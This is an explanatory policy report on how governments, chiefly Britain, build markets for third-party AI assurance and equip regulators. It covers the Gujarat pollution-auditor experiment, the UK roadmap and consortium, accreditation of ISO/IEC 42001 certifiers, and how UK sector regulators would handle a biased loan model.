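# How governments build AI assurance markets and equip regulators to oversee AI

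## What AI assurance is and why governments intervene in the market for it

AI assurance is the work of finding out whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling other people. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against a benchmark or a rule, and communicating the findings. It ranges from a workshop where staff list what might go wrong to a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, and companies do much of it themselves. Governments in Britain, the European Union, the United States, Singapore and Australia want someone other than the developer to do more of it. Some encourage a market of private testers and auditors, some require outside checks by law, and some build up the public bodies that supervise AI.

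People in the field use "audit" and "assurance" loosely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" to mean a check of what a system does, usually carried out after its release to find fault. Assurance, as they define it, also covers how the system was built and continues throughout its life, so an audit is one kind of assurance.

### Who does the checking

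If a company that sells software for sifting job applications tests its own tool for bias, that is a first-party check. If an employer tries the tool out before buying it, that is a second-party check, because the employer has an interest in the tool as a user. A third-party check is done by someone independent of both. These definitions come from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

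Some writers use "third-party" more loosely. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, taken literally, includes an employee in another department of the same company. The difference matters to the public. Cooper, writing for BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, describes government focus groups in which 35 people cared as much about who performs the checks as about what the checks contain. They distrusted checks done only by a profit-seeking developer.

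### From standard to regulator

An independent check of the hiring tool begins with a standard, a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something. ISO/IEC TR 24027, for example, covers measuring bias in AI systems. The UK government's guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A method for measuring bias does not determine how much bias is acceptable, so someone has to decide that before the tool can pass or fail.

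The same guide illustrates the tester's role with a bias audit of a recruitment tool. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, asks for data and access to the system, and measures which candidates the tool lets through. The auditor finds that the tool favours candidates from a certain area. Home addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so this preference may hide discrimination, and the auditor recommends changes.

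A test produces a finding. Certification goes further, with an independent body stating in writing that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. The certifier may then repeat some of its checks from time to time, since what it certified may have changed.

Accreditation bodies examine testers and certifiers and formally recognise those that are competent and impartial. Britain has one national accreditation body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a company that wants a certificate for the way it manages AI must meet ISO/IEC 42001, while the certifier must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, reproduces the independence rule in ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers may not sell their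 ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, because they would then be assessing their own work. But in the British example the auditor also helps the developers carry out its recommendations, and a rule about management systems would not obviously prevent that.

Accreditation bodies are at the top of the chain and rely on trust in one another. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard and inspect each other.

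The regulator is outside this chain. It enforces the law and treats a certificate as evidence at most. If the hiring tool misuses personal data in Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office can act regardless of which certificates the vendor holds. A vendor could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a tool that favours certain postcodes, because the certificate covers how the company manages its AI work and does not certify individual products.

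Accredited certification is new for AI. BSI (2025), Britain's standards body, which also sells certification, announced on 17 November 2025 that it was the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB (2026), a certification company, to certify individuals who implement and audit AI management systems.

### Why the market may fail

The economist George Akerlof described one basic problem in a 1970 paper about used cars. Sellers know whether their cars are sound and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that suits a car of average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers lower their offers, and the trade in good cars can stop even though some people would gladly pay for one.

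The same thing could happen to audits. In an invented example, a thorough bias audit costs the auditor £40,000 and is worth £50,000 to the client, while a shallow one costs £10,000 and is worth £12,000. If clients cannot tell the two apart and guess that half of all auditors are thorough, they will pay at most £31,000. That is less than a thorough audit costs, so thorough auditors leave the market and only shallow ones stay.

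There are signs that buyers struggle to judge the quality of AI assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 500 firms selling assurance in the UK and concedes that the quality of what they sell is "currently unclear". It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. In *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, BSI described a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers, though BSI sells accredited assurance and benefits from such concerns. Accreditation is the usual remedy because it gives buyers a sign of quality to look for.

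Unlike Akerlof's buyer, who wants a good car, a company that pays for an audit of its own product may prefer a clean report to a true one, and it chooses the auditor. An auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if everyone involved can judge quality. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers of the most capable AI models can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on confidential information. They want standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models and so have a stake in demand for audits, but the conflict of interest they describe also exists in other industries.

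Auditors can also struggle to get the information they need. According to the UK government's roadmap, an auditor may need to see the system's training data and outputs, its algorithm and parameters, the limits on its intended use, and records of how the company monitors and changes it. Companies withhold this material to protect trade secrets, or because they do not know what the auditor needs and fear sharing too much. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that the vendor of a hiring tool has a policy on bias, but cannot confirm whether the tool is biased.

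Some of the people with the most at stake are also outside the market. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects neither buys the tool nor pays for the audit, and often never learns what happened. The vendor bears the consequences of that harm only to the extent that the law or its customers impose them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The clearest evidence on what happens when auditors depend on the firms they audit comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator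 recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were presumably issuing reports without taking all the samples.

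The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small margin.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
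- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules so that the researchers could check the auditors' reports. Auditors under the old rules reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

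The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change. Some fudging continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made it look larger. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

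The regulator's enforcement record explains that pattern well. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than half. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an accurate report, and they were the ones that cut their pollution. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call the numbers "far from definitive".

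### What carries over to AI

The finding about incentives probably carries over to AI, since nothing about it seems specific to factories. Gujarat already had rules on competence, rotation and false reporting, much like those now proposed for AI auditors, but auditors still cheated while their clients hired and paid them. The same firms became more honest when their clients no longer paid them directly and someone repeated their work. Any one of the four changes may not work alone. The researchers tested them as a package and think the parts depend on each other. For example, without back-checks, an auditor could accept a generous fee, skimp on the work and keep the money saved. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

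Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar numbers, but many properties of AI systems have no agreed instrument, and the UK government acknowledges in its roadmap that technical standards are still developing. A vendor may also update a model between the audit and the back-check, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Back-checkers would need a frozen copy of the system, or at least a record of exactly which version the auditor tested.

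Random assignment needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and more volunteers than the scheme could use. Auditing a leading AI developer, however, may require rare expertise, tight security and months of learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods where getting to know a client is costly. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.

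The hiring tool is therefore a better candidate for the Gujarat treatment than a frontier model (a general-purpose model near the limit of current capability). Vendors sell many broadly similar hiring tools, and auditors can report at least some results as pass rates for different groups. Even in Gujarat, the effect on pollution depended on legal limits and on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI vendor has much less reason to change anything after a truthful audit if its product breaks no clear rule or if no authority reads the audit.

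### When a firm buys assurance

Leaving aside conscience, a firm will buy assurance if the profit on the extra sales it brings, plus the reduction in expected liability, exceeds its cost. In symbols:

S + (p₀ − p₁) × D > C

S is the profit on extra sales. D is what a lawsuit or scandal would cost the firm. The probability of such an event is p₀ without assurance and p₁ with assurance. C is the full cost of the assurance, including staff time.

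Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bias audit would cost the hiring-tool vendor £60,000. The audit would win the vendor two extra customers, each worth £15,000 in profit, and cut the chance of a £1 million discrimination case from 4% to 3%, which is worth £10,000. The benefits total £40,000, which is less than the audit costs, so the vendor does not buy it. The table shows how different policies change this calculation, with all figures in thousands of pounds.

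| Policy | Profit on extra sales | Lower expected liability | Expected fine avoided | Cost to vendor | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | −20 |
| Mandate: £500,000 fine, 10% chance of detection | 30 | 10 | 50 | 60 | +30 |
| Same mandate, 2% chance of detection | 30 | 10 | 10 | 60 | −10 |
| Procurement: a public contract open only to audited tools, worth £35,000 in profit | 65 | 10 | 0 | 60 | +15 |
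| Liability: the same case would now cost £4 million | 30 | 40 | 0 | 60 | +10 |
| Subsidy: a £25,000 grant towards the audit | 30 | 10 | 0 | 35 | +5 |

A mandate that nobody enforces may fail to change the vendor's decision, as the third row shows. Customers and financiers can also influence that decision without any new law. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British technology trade body techUK, investors already require evidence of assurance before they invest, and insurers consider it when they decide on cover.

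The condition does not account for the quality of the audit, which is why the Gujarat example is relevant here. Suppose a shallow audit costs the vendor £10,000, impresses the same two customers and does nothing to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. With no policy, the shallow audit leaves the vendor £20,000 better off, while the thorough audit left it £20,000 worse off. Under the well-enforced mandate, the vendor gains £70,000 from the shallow audit and £30,000 from the thorough one. Policies that raise demand can therefore enlarge the market for bad audits, unless someone also checks the auditors. Stricter liability is a partial exception, because the vendor benefits under it only if the risk actually falls.

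### Regulators and AI safety institutes

The force of a mandate depends on regulatory capacity, which is the legal powers, staff, skills, money, tools and access to information that a regulator needs to do its work. In the case of the hiring tool, the regulator would first need a way to learn that there is a problem. It would also need the power to demand the vendor's records and punish a breach, and enough staff to take up the case, including some who can tell a sound bias test from a poor one. Finally, it would need enough money to see a court case through, and the data and computers to run the tool for itself.

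A regulator can be strong in one of these and still be ineffective because it lacks another. The Gujarat board supervised about 20,000 plants and had enough power. In the year before the experiment, it cut off utilities to roughly one in ten of the plants that Duflo and colleagues studied. But it lacked information it could trust, so it gave the audits little more than a formal review. Good private assurance could supply that kind of information, but only if the regulator, or someone acting for it, has the skill to catch bad auditors.

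AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and research the risks, but they usually have no power to make or enforce rules. Britain set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's roadmap describes its task as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and contrasts this focus with assurance across the whole chain of companies that build and use AI. The institute would be unlikely to examine an ordinary hiring tool. Data protection and discrimination regulators oversee that kind of product, and they can investigate and penalise a company but may know much less about the newest models.

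An institute can advise a regulator or build tests for it. Because taxpayers fund the institute, it does not depend on developers for fees. But without legal powers, it has to ask developers for models and internal information, much as a private auditor does, and they can refuse.

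## Britain's plan to grow a market for third-party AI assurance

No general law in Britain requires companies to have outsiders check their AI systems. The government has instead tried to improve the supply of such checks, hoping that companies will buy more assurance once they can trust it and find providers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) designed this policy under Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026.

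### What the government counted

The policy grew out of DSIT's 2024 market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis. Other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders online, interviewed 30 senior leaders and ran the focus groups that Cooper describes.

The study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,600 people and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they use to produce it. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain's market was larger than those of the US, Germany and France.

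| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

A company counts as specialised if assurance is part of its core offering. The 84 specialised companies, most of them small, contribute £0.36 billion, or a little over a third of the total. An official study in 2023 found only 17 such companies. DSIT attributes the increase to rapid growth, though a more thorough search may explain some of it.

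None of these figures gives the size of the third-party market. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers, and a developer that checks its own product is doing first-party assurance. Specialised and diversified firms together make up about half of the 524, but not all of them sell independent checks. DSIT found that suppliers mainly sell advice and training that help clients set up their own processes, and software for testing AI systems. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government acknowledges that third-party firms are a "relatively small portion" of the market but gives no figure. It also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, a count that presumably excludes foreign companies selling in Britain.

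### Two forecasts for 2035

The 2024 study forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035. Ten months later, the roadmap raised the figure to £18.8 billion. The market would have to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 by about 18.5% a year to meet the first forecast and about 30.5% a year to meet the second.

The forecasts differ because they are based on different assumptions. According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, the lower one extends the growth of the previous five years and assumes that many of the existing barriers remain. The minister's foreword to the DSIT study is confusing on this point, because it says the market could exceed £6.53 billion "if action is taken", when the forecast was that the market could reach that figure without much action.

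The higher figure, £18.8 billion, applies "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". That condition relates to assurance only indirectly, in that more organisations using AI would mean more to check. But the UK government does not explain how it reached the figure, so readers cannot tell how much adoption it assumes or how much each adopter would spend on assurance.

Neither number deserves much weight. The lower one extrapolates five years of growth in a very young market over another eleven. DSIT's estimate of how much more customers might spend than they do now ranges from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. Still, the larger forecast has become the standard one, though commentators sometimes misquote it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the market at nearly £20 billion by 2030, five years earlier than the roadmap does.

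### What holds the market back

DSIT promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 but published it on 3 September 2025. It lists four barriers to third-party assurance: quality, skills, innovation and access to information.

Buyers had few credentials to help them judge quality. When the roadmap came out, people could already earn certificates in AI assurance, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

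Skills are scarce partly because the job needs an unusual mixture of them. An auditor may have to understand machine learning, the law, technical standards and the client's industry. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that AI auditors must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Assurance firms were training auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. Most of the skills appear in existing occupational standards, but those standards do not mention AI audit or list the combination of skills it requires.

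The government considered three ways to improve auditors' access to information. The first is a secure computing environment in which an auditor can examine a system without being able to copy it. The AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this kind of environment. The second is a transparency standard, and the third is official guidance on what clients should share. The government chose to start by mapping what information different kinds of auditor need, as a basis for guidance. It did not propose a legal right of access, so clients can still withhold their training data.

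The fourth barrier, innovation, is that some testing methods do not exist yet. Assurance firms see little of how developers build the most capable models, so it is hard to design tests for those models, and investors have little reason to fund the work. DSIT had made a small start with its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI systems for bias. One team worked on recruitment. The challenge ended in March 2025.

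Frontier Economics had described four barriers in different terms, and the roadmap largely leaves out one of them. Assurance benefits people who do not pay for it, a "positive externality", so companies buy too little. Frontier Economics also suggested five areas for policy, which included professional standards, research funding, a consortium and incentives for companies to take up assurance. The roadmap acts on the first three of these. Its closest step to an incentive is a promise to explore paying for pilots of new assurance methods at the government's AI Adoption Hubs.

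### Three routes to quality

The government considered three ways to show buyers that an assurance provider is competent: approving the person, the method or the firm. Certifying AI products themselves was out of scope.

The first route is professionalisation, which means approving people. This can be done through certification, where someone studies a subject and earns a certificate, or registration, where a professional authority assesses the skills and experience a person already has. Teachers, dentists and lawyers are registered this way. The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a standard of competence for cybersecurity workers and defined the specialisms within the field.

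Process certification approves a method. A firm that audits hiring tools might obtain a certificate for its bias-testing procedure, and clients would then know that it tests in a consistent, repeatable way. The roadmap uses cybersecurity to illustrate the drawbacks. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, so one certificate might cover only part of a job. Certifying a method too early could also suggest that experts agree on it when they do not.

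Under the third route, UKAS would accredit assurance firms as competent and impartial. Accreditation needs a standard to assess firms against, and few suitable ones existed in 2025. The firms' services also varied so much that it would have been hard to write general requirements for all of them.

The government chose to start with professionalisation because it judged the market too immature for the other two. There is a good case for that order, since a competent person can adapt to new systems and testing methods, whereas a method can't be certified until it is settled. The government asked for a code of ethics and a description of the skills required before any regulated professional body is set up. It suggested certifying AI auditing first because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field.

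However, approving individual auditors does little about the conflict of interest they have because their clients pay them. Gujarat's licensing rules did not stop auditors from filing false reports. A professional register could make AI auditors more competent without making them more willing to give a client bad news.

### The consortium

The government gave the groundwork to an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which it launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the other founding members are:

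- UKAS and BSI
- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for measurement standards in Britain
- the Chartered Quality Institute, a professional body for people who manage quality
- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body whose *Going Pro?* examines the professionalisation of AI assurance
- two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith

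techUK runs a separate advisory group for industry.

Under the roadmap, the consortium's first-year tasks were to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and competencies, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from clients. BCS has added recommendations on data standards and on how the profession should grow. BCS expects practitioners to show they follow the code by joining a register, but the consortium has not yet decided between registration and certification.

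techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference on 28 September, describes work on the code, the skills framework and the information map as still under way. It adds that the field has no agreed competency framework, no clear career path and no professional body to uphold standards. That is roughly where the field stood when the roadmap appeared. The consortium's first year runs until about June 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure.

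The consortium's membership deserves some scrutiny because BCS and BSI stand to gain if it recommends more certification. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it took charge of the consortium, which will advise on one, and BSI sells certification. It would still be odd to leave them out, since they know more than most about running such schemes. BCS says that the code will deal with auditors' independence, but it does not list who chooses and pays the auditor among the consortium's subjects.

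### Accreditation moved faster

UKAS had begun work on accreditation before the roadmap appeared, and accreditation has produced results sooner than the route the government prioritised. UKAS accredits certifiers that check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. In September 2025, it reported that seven certifiers were close to completing its pilot: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Twelve more were applying. UKAS had also formed an expert committee to define a good certification audit, and its assessors were observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India.

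ISOQAR had joined BSI as an accredited certifier by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced its accreditation. A British company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can now choose between accredited certifiers, which it could not do when the government wrote the roadmap. UKAS has also accredited PECB, which has begun to close the gap in accredited certificates for individuals.

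These accreditations are for firms that certify management systems. They don't help a small firm that only tests hiring tools for bias, and its clients still can't rely on accreditation to tell whether those tests are sound. The government's roadmap called existing efforts "limited" in scope, and they still are. Accreditation moved quickly here because UKAS had a finished international standard to work from, which most other kinds of AI assurance lack.

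### The fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The roadmap's main financial commitment was an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of finding and dealing with the risks of highly capable AI systems. The first round of applications was planned for spring 2026.

Most of the money in the Assurance Innovation Fund may already be committed. In January 2026, DSIT signed a four-year contract with NPL to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. The official contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), puts its value at £10.5 million before VAT. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, on the grounds that no other supplier had the technical ability. *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement*, from BMTA, a trade association for measurement and testing, and Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) both describe the Centre as a project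 under the fund.

If the whole contract is paid from the fund, about £500,000 is left for everyone else. This is an inference, because the contract notice does not mention the fund. techUK's programme for the September conference still discusses what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that some money remained for grants and that the spring round had been delayed. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, listed the fund as active in July but did not name any awards.

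Spending the money on measurement is easier to defend than the lack of clarity about that spending. Without agreed ways to measure properties such as bias, buyers cannot easily compare providers, and back-checks like Gujarat's would be hard to run. NPL specialises in metrology, the science of measurement, which includes working out how uncertain a result is. Crick explains that this matters to buyers because a test shows how a system performed on one set of data, but they need to know how far the result applies to their own data, staff and ways of working.

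According to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the Centre will develop the science of testing AI, help companies try out new assurance methods in real settings, and share knowledge across the field. In September 2026 it asked the public which testing problems it should tackle first, with answers due by 9 October, and it scheduled its official launch for 10 November.

The contract sets undemanding targets. The DSIT notice requires at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total, and the Centre could meet both targets without producing any tests that auditors use.

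### Can better supply create demand?

Nearly all of the programme's measures target the supply of assurance. A sceptic could argue that companies buy little of it because they are not required to, and that better training and certification for auditors would not change that.

Supply can affect demand, and the objection goes too far if it means otherwise. In the earlier example, a £60,000 audit was worth only £40,000 to the hiring-tool vendor. The vendor would buy if auditors became easier to find and the price fell below £40,000. It would also buy if a trusted certificate brought in two more customers than an unknown auditor's report would. The market has grown quickly without a general duty to use assurance, and Frontier Economics based its forecast on that growth. techUK reports interest from investors and insurers, and says procurement teams are starting to treat good AI governance as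 a contractual obligation. However, techUK has reason to be optimistic because it is the technology industry's trade body and a partner in the programme.

The evidence on who buys assurance, and why, gives the sceptic more support. DSIT found that most customers want to protect their reputations. That motive is weak when the people harmed never find out, as with rejected job applicants. Many of the specialised firms' customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, which are heavily regulated and used to outside checks. DSIT also cites research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, which found that more British customers were looking to foreign laws when they sought assurance, such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits. So part of the demand in Britain comes from legal duties that other governments impose.

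Many companies also do not know what British law already expects of them. In DSIT's survey, only 44% of business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing regulations. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments (98%), but fewer knew of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%), in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Clearer guidance could create some demand without a new law. DRCF's *AI Assurance* cites risk assessment guidance from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which recommends that online services consider the results of outside assessments. The guidance classes these results as "enhanced inputs", but services can decline to use them.

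Government purchasing offers a middle option between persuasion and a general duty. In 2024 DSIT planned to build AI Management Essentials into procurement policy, but this tool is a self-assessment questionnaire, so it would create little work for third parties. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to go further by having the AI Security Institute set requirements for assuring AI in critical infrastructure and UKAS certify the British firms that meet them. Public bodies would then have a list of approved suppliers, and certification would also help those firms win private customers. They acknowledge that the institute would need a wider remit.

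Defence is an obvious place to try to grow the AI assurance market, because the government is the main customer. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and Imperial College London's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance studied this market through interviews, and their briefing paper found that a range of factors hold back both supply and demand, according to techUK's summary, *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026). If demand is weak even where mistakes can cost lives and the state writes the contracts, better training for auditors is unlikely to be enough to grow the market elsewhere.

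The government still has a reason to work on supply first, because requiring companies to buy audits before auditors improve could enlarge the market for shallow ones. It could improve the auditors now and require audits later, at least for systems that can seriously harm people who have no say in buying them. But the roadmap does not include a later requirement, and without one the programme will probably help companies that already want assurance and change little for the rest.

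### After the change of government

The programme has survived the change of government in 2026, at least in practice. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who announced the consortium in June, is still the minister for AI. In an October speech at Imperial College, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the prime minister had given the role a seat at the cabinet table. The consortium was at work in late September, and NPL's contract runs until March 2030. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now has officials working on AI adoption and the growth of the AI industry, and NPL scheduled one of them to give the government's keynote at the Centre's launch, after a video address from Narayan. This falls short of a formal decision to readopt the roadmap, but a government that wanted to drop it would be unlikely to have a minister and an official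 help launch its largest project.

The roadmap treated assurance mainly as a source of growth and a way to encourage companies to use AI, but Narayan's later speech was about protecting the public. It opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created after earlier child labour laws had achieved little for lack of enforcement. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say that this would include a duty to buy assurance.

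On the same day, the government promised support for "AI verification". Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes this as a new field for checking whether claims about how AI systems were developed, tested and assessed stand up to scrutiny. Verification overlaps considerably with third-party assurance, although the announcement ties it to serious risks from advanced AI rather than to everyday products such as hiring tools. The government said details would follow "in the coming months".

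They do not appear to have followed by early December 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a large set of AI measures on 24 October. The safety measures include an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a laboratory to guard against biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's increase alone is more than ten times the size of the Assurance Innovation Fund, and it pays for testing by the state. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still urging the institute to consider a verification research programme with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research.

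## Britain's sector regulators: existing powers applied to AI

Companies that use AI in Britain already have to obey the laws on lending, medicines, discrimination and personal data. In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose to rely on those laws and on the regulators that enforce them. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed neither a general AI statute nor a new AI regulator. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own sectors:

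- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack throughout their lives.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to an appropriate degree, how it reaches decisions.
- **Fairness:** systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system.
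- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

The principles placed no new legal duties on companies. Each regulator was to interpret them for its sector and use the powers it already had, so a principle has force only where existing law supports it. The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, but it left office in 2024 without doing so.

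A good argument for this design is that a faulty medical scanner and an unfair loan decision cause different kinds of harm, and the medicines and finance regulators already understand their own industries. But *AI regulation in the UK*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that the same general-purpose models are now used in every sector. It also describes a change of emphasis under Labour. The white paper envisaged regulators using their enforcement powers on AI, while the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote innovation.

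### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on personal loans, and the model refuses someone with a steady income and no missed payments. No employee looks at the application. The model has learned that borrowers from the applicant's postcode default more often, and many people there belong to the same ethnic minority as the applicant. Four authorities could take an interest in the refusal.

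The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how the bank treats its customers. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers and to check whether some groups fare worse. The duty doesn't give anyone a right to a loan, but a bank that never looked at whom its model rejects would struggle to show compliance. The FCA can also hold a named senior manager responsible, even if an outside supplier built the model. The applicant can complain to the bank and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

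The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, the Bank's 2023 principles on model risk apply to any technology, but the Bank deliberately included points relevant to AI. Banks covered by the principles must keep a list of their models, grade the risk of each and have someone other than the developers validate it. The validator can be a colleague from another department, so this may still be a first-party check. The PRA also has limited reason to care about this refusal, because a model that turns away good customers from a single postcode costs the bank only a little profit, while one that lends too freely could endanger it.

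The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which requires the bank to use personal data fairly. Because no employee was meaningfully involved in the decision, the bank must also tell the applicant about it and let them put their case, ask for a human review and contest the result. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept these safeguards but allowed companies to automate more kinds of decision. The ICO planned new guidance and a statutory code of practice to explain the rules.

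Finally, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits the bank from discriminating when it provides services. Relying on postcodes could be indirect discrimination if it puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the bank cannot justify it as a proportionate way to limit defaults. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can investigate, but an applicant who wants compensation usually has to sue.

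These duties overlap, so the same postcode effect could breach the Consumer Duty, data protection law and equality law, each of which applies a different test. Complying with one can also make it harder to comply with another. To find out whether its model disadvantages an ethnic group, the bank needs to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The law allows equality monitoring under certain conditions, but a cautious bank may decide it is safer not to check.

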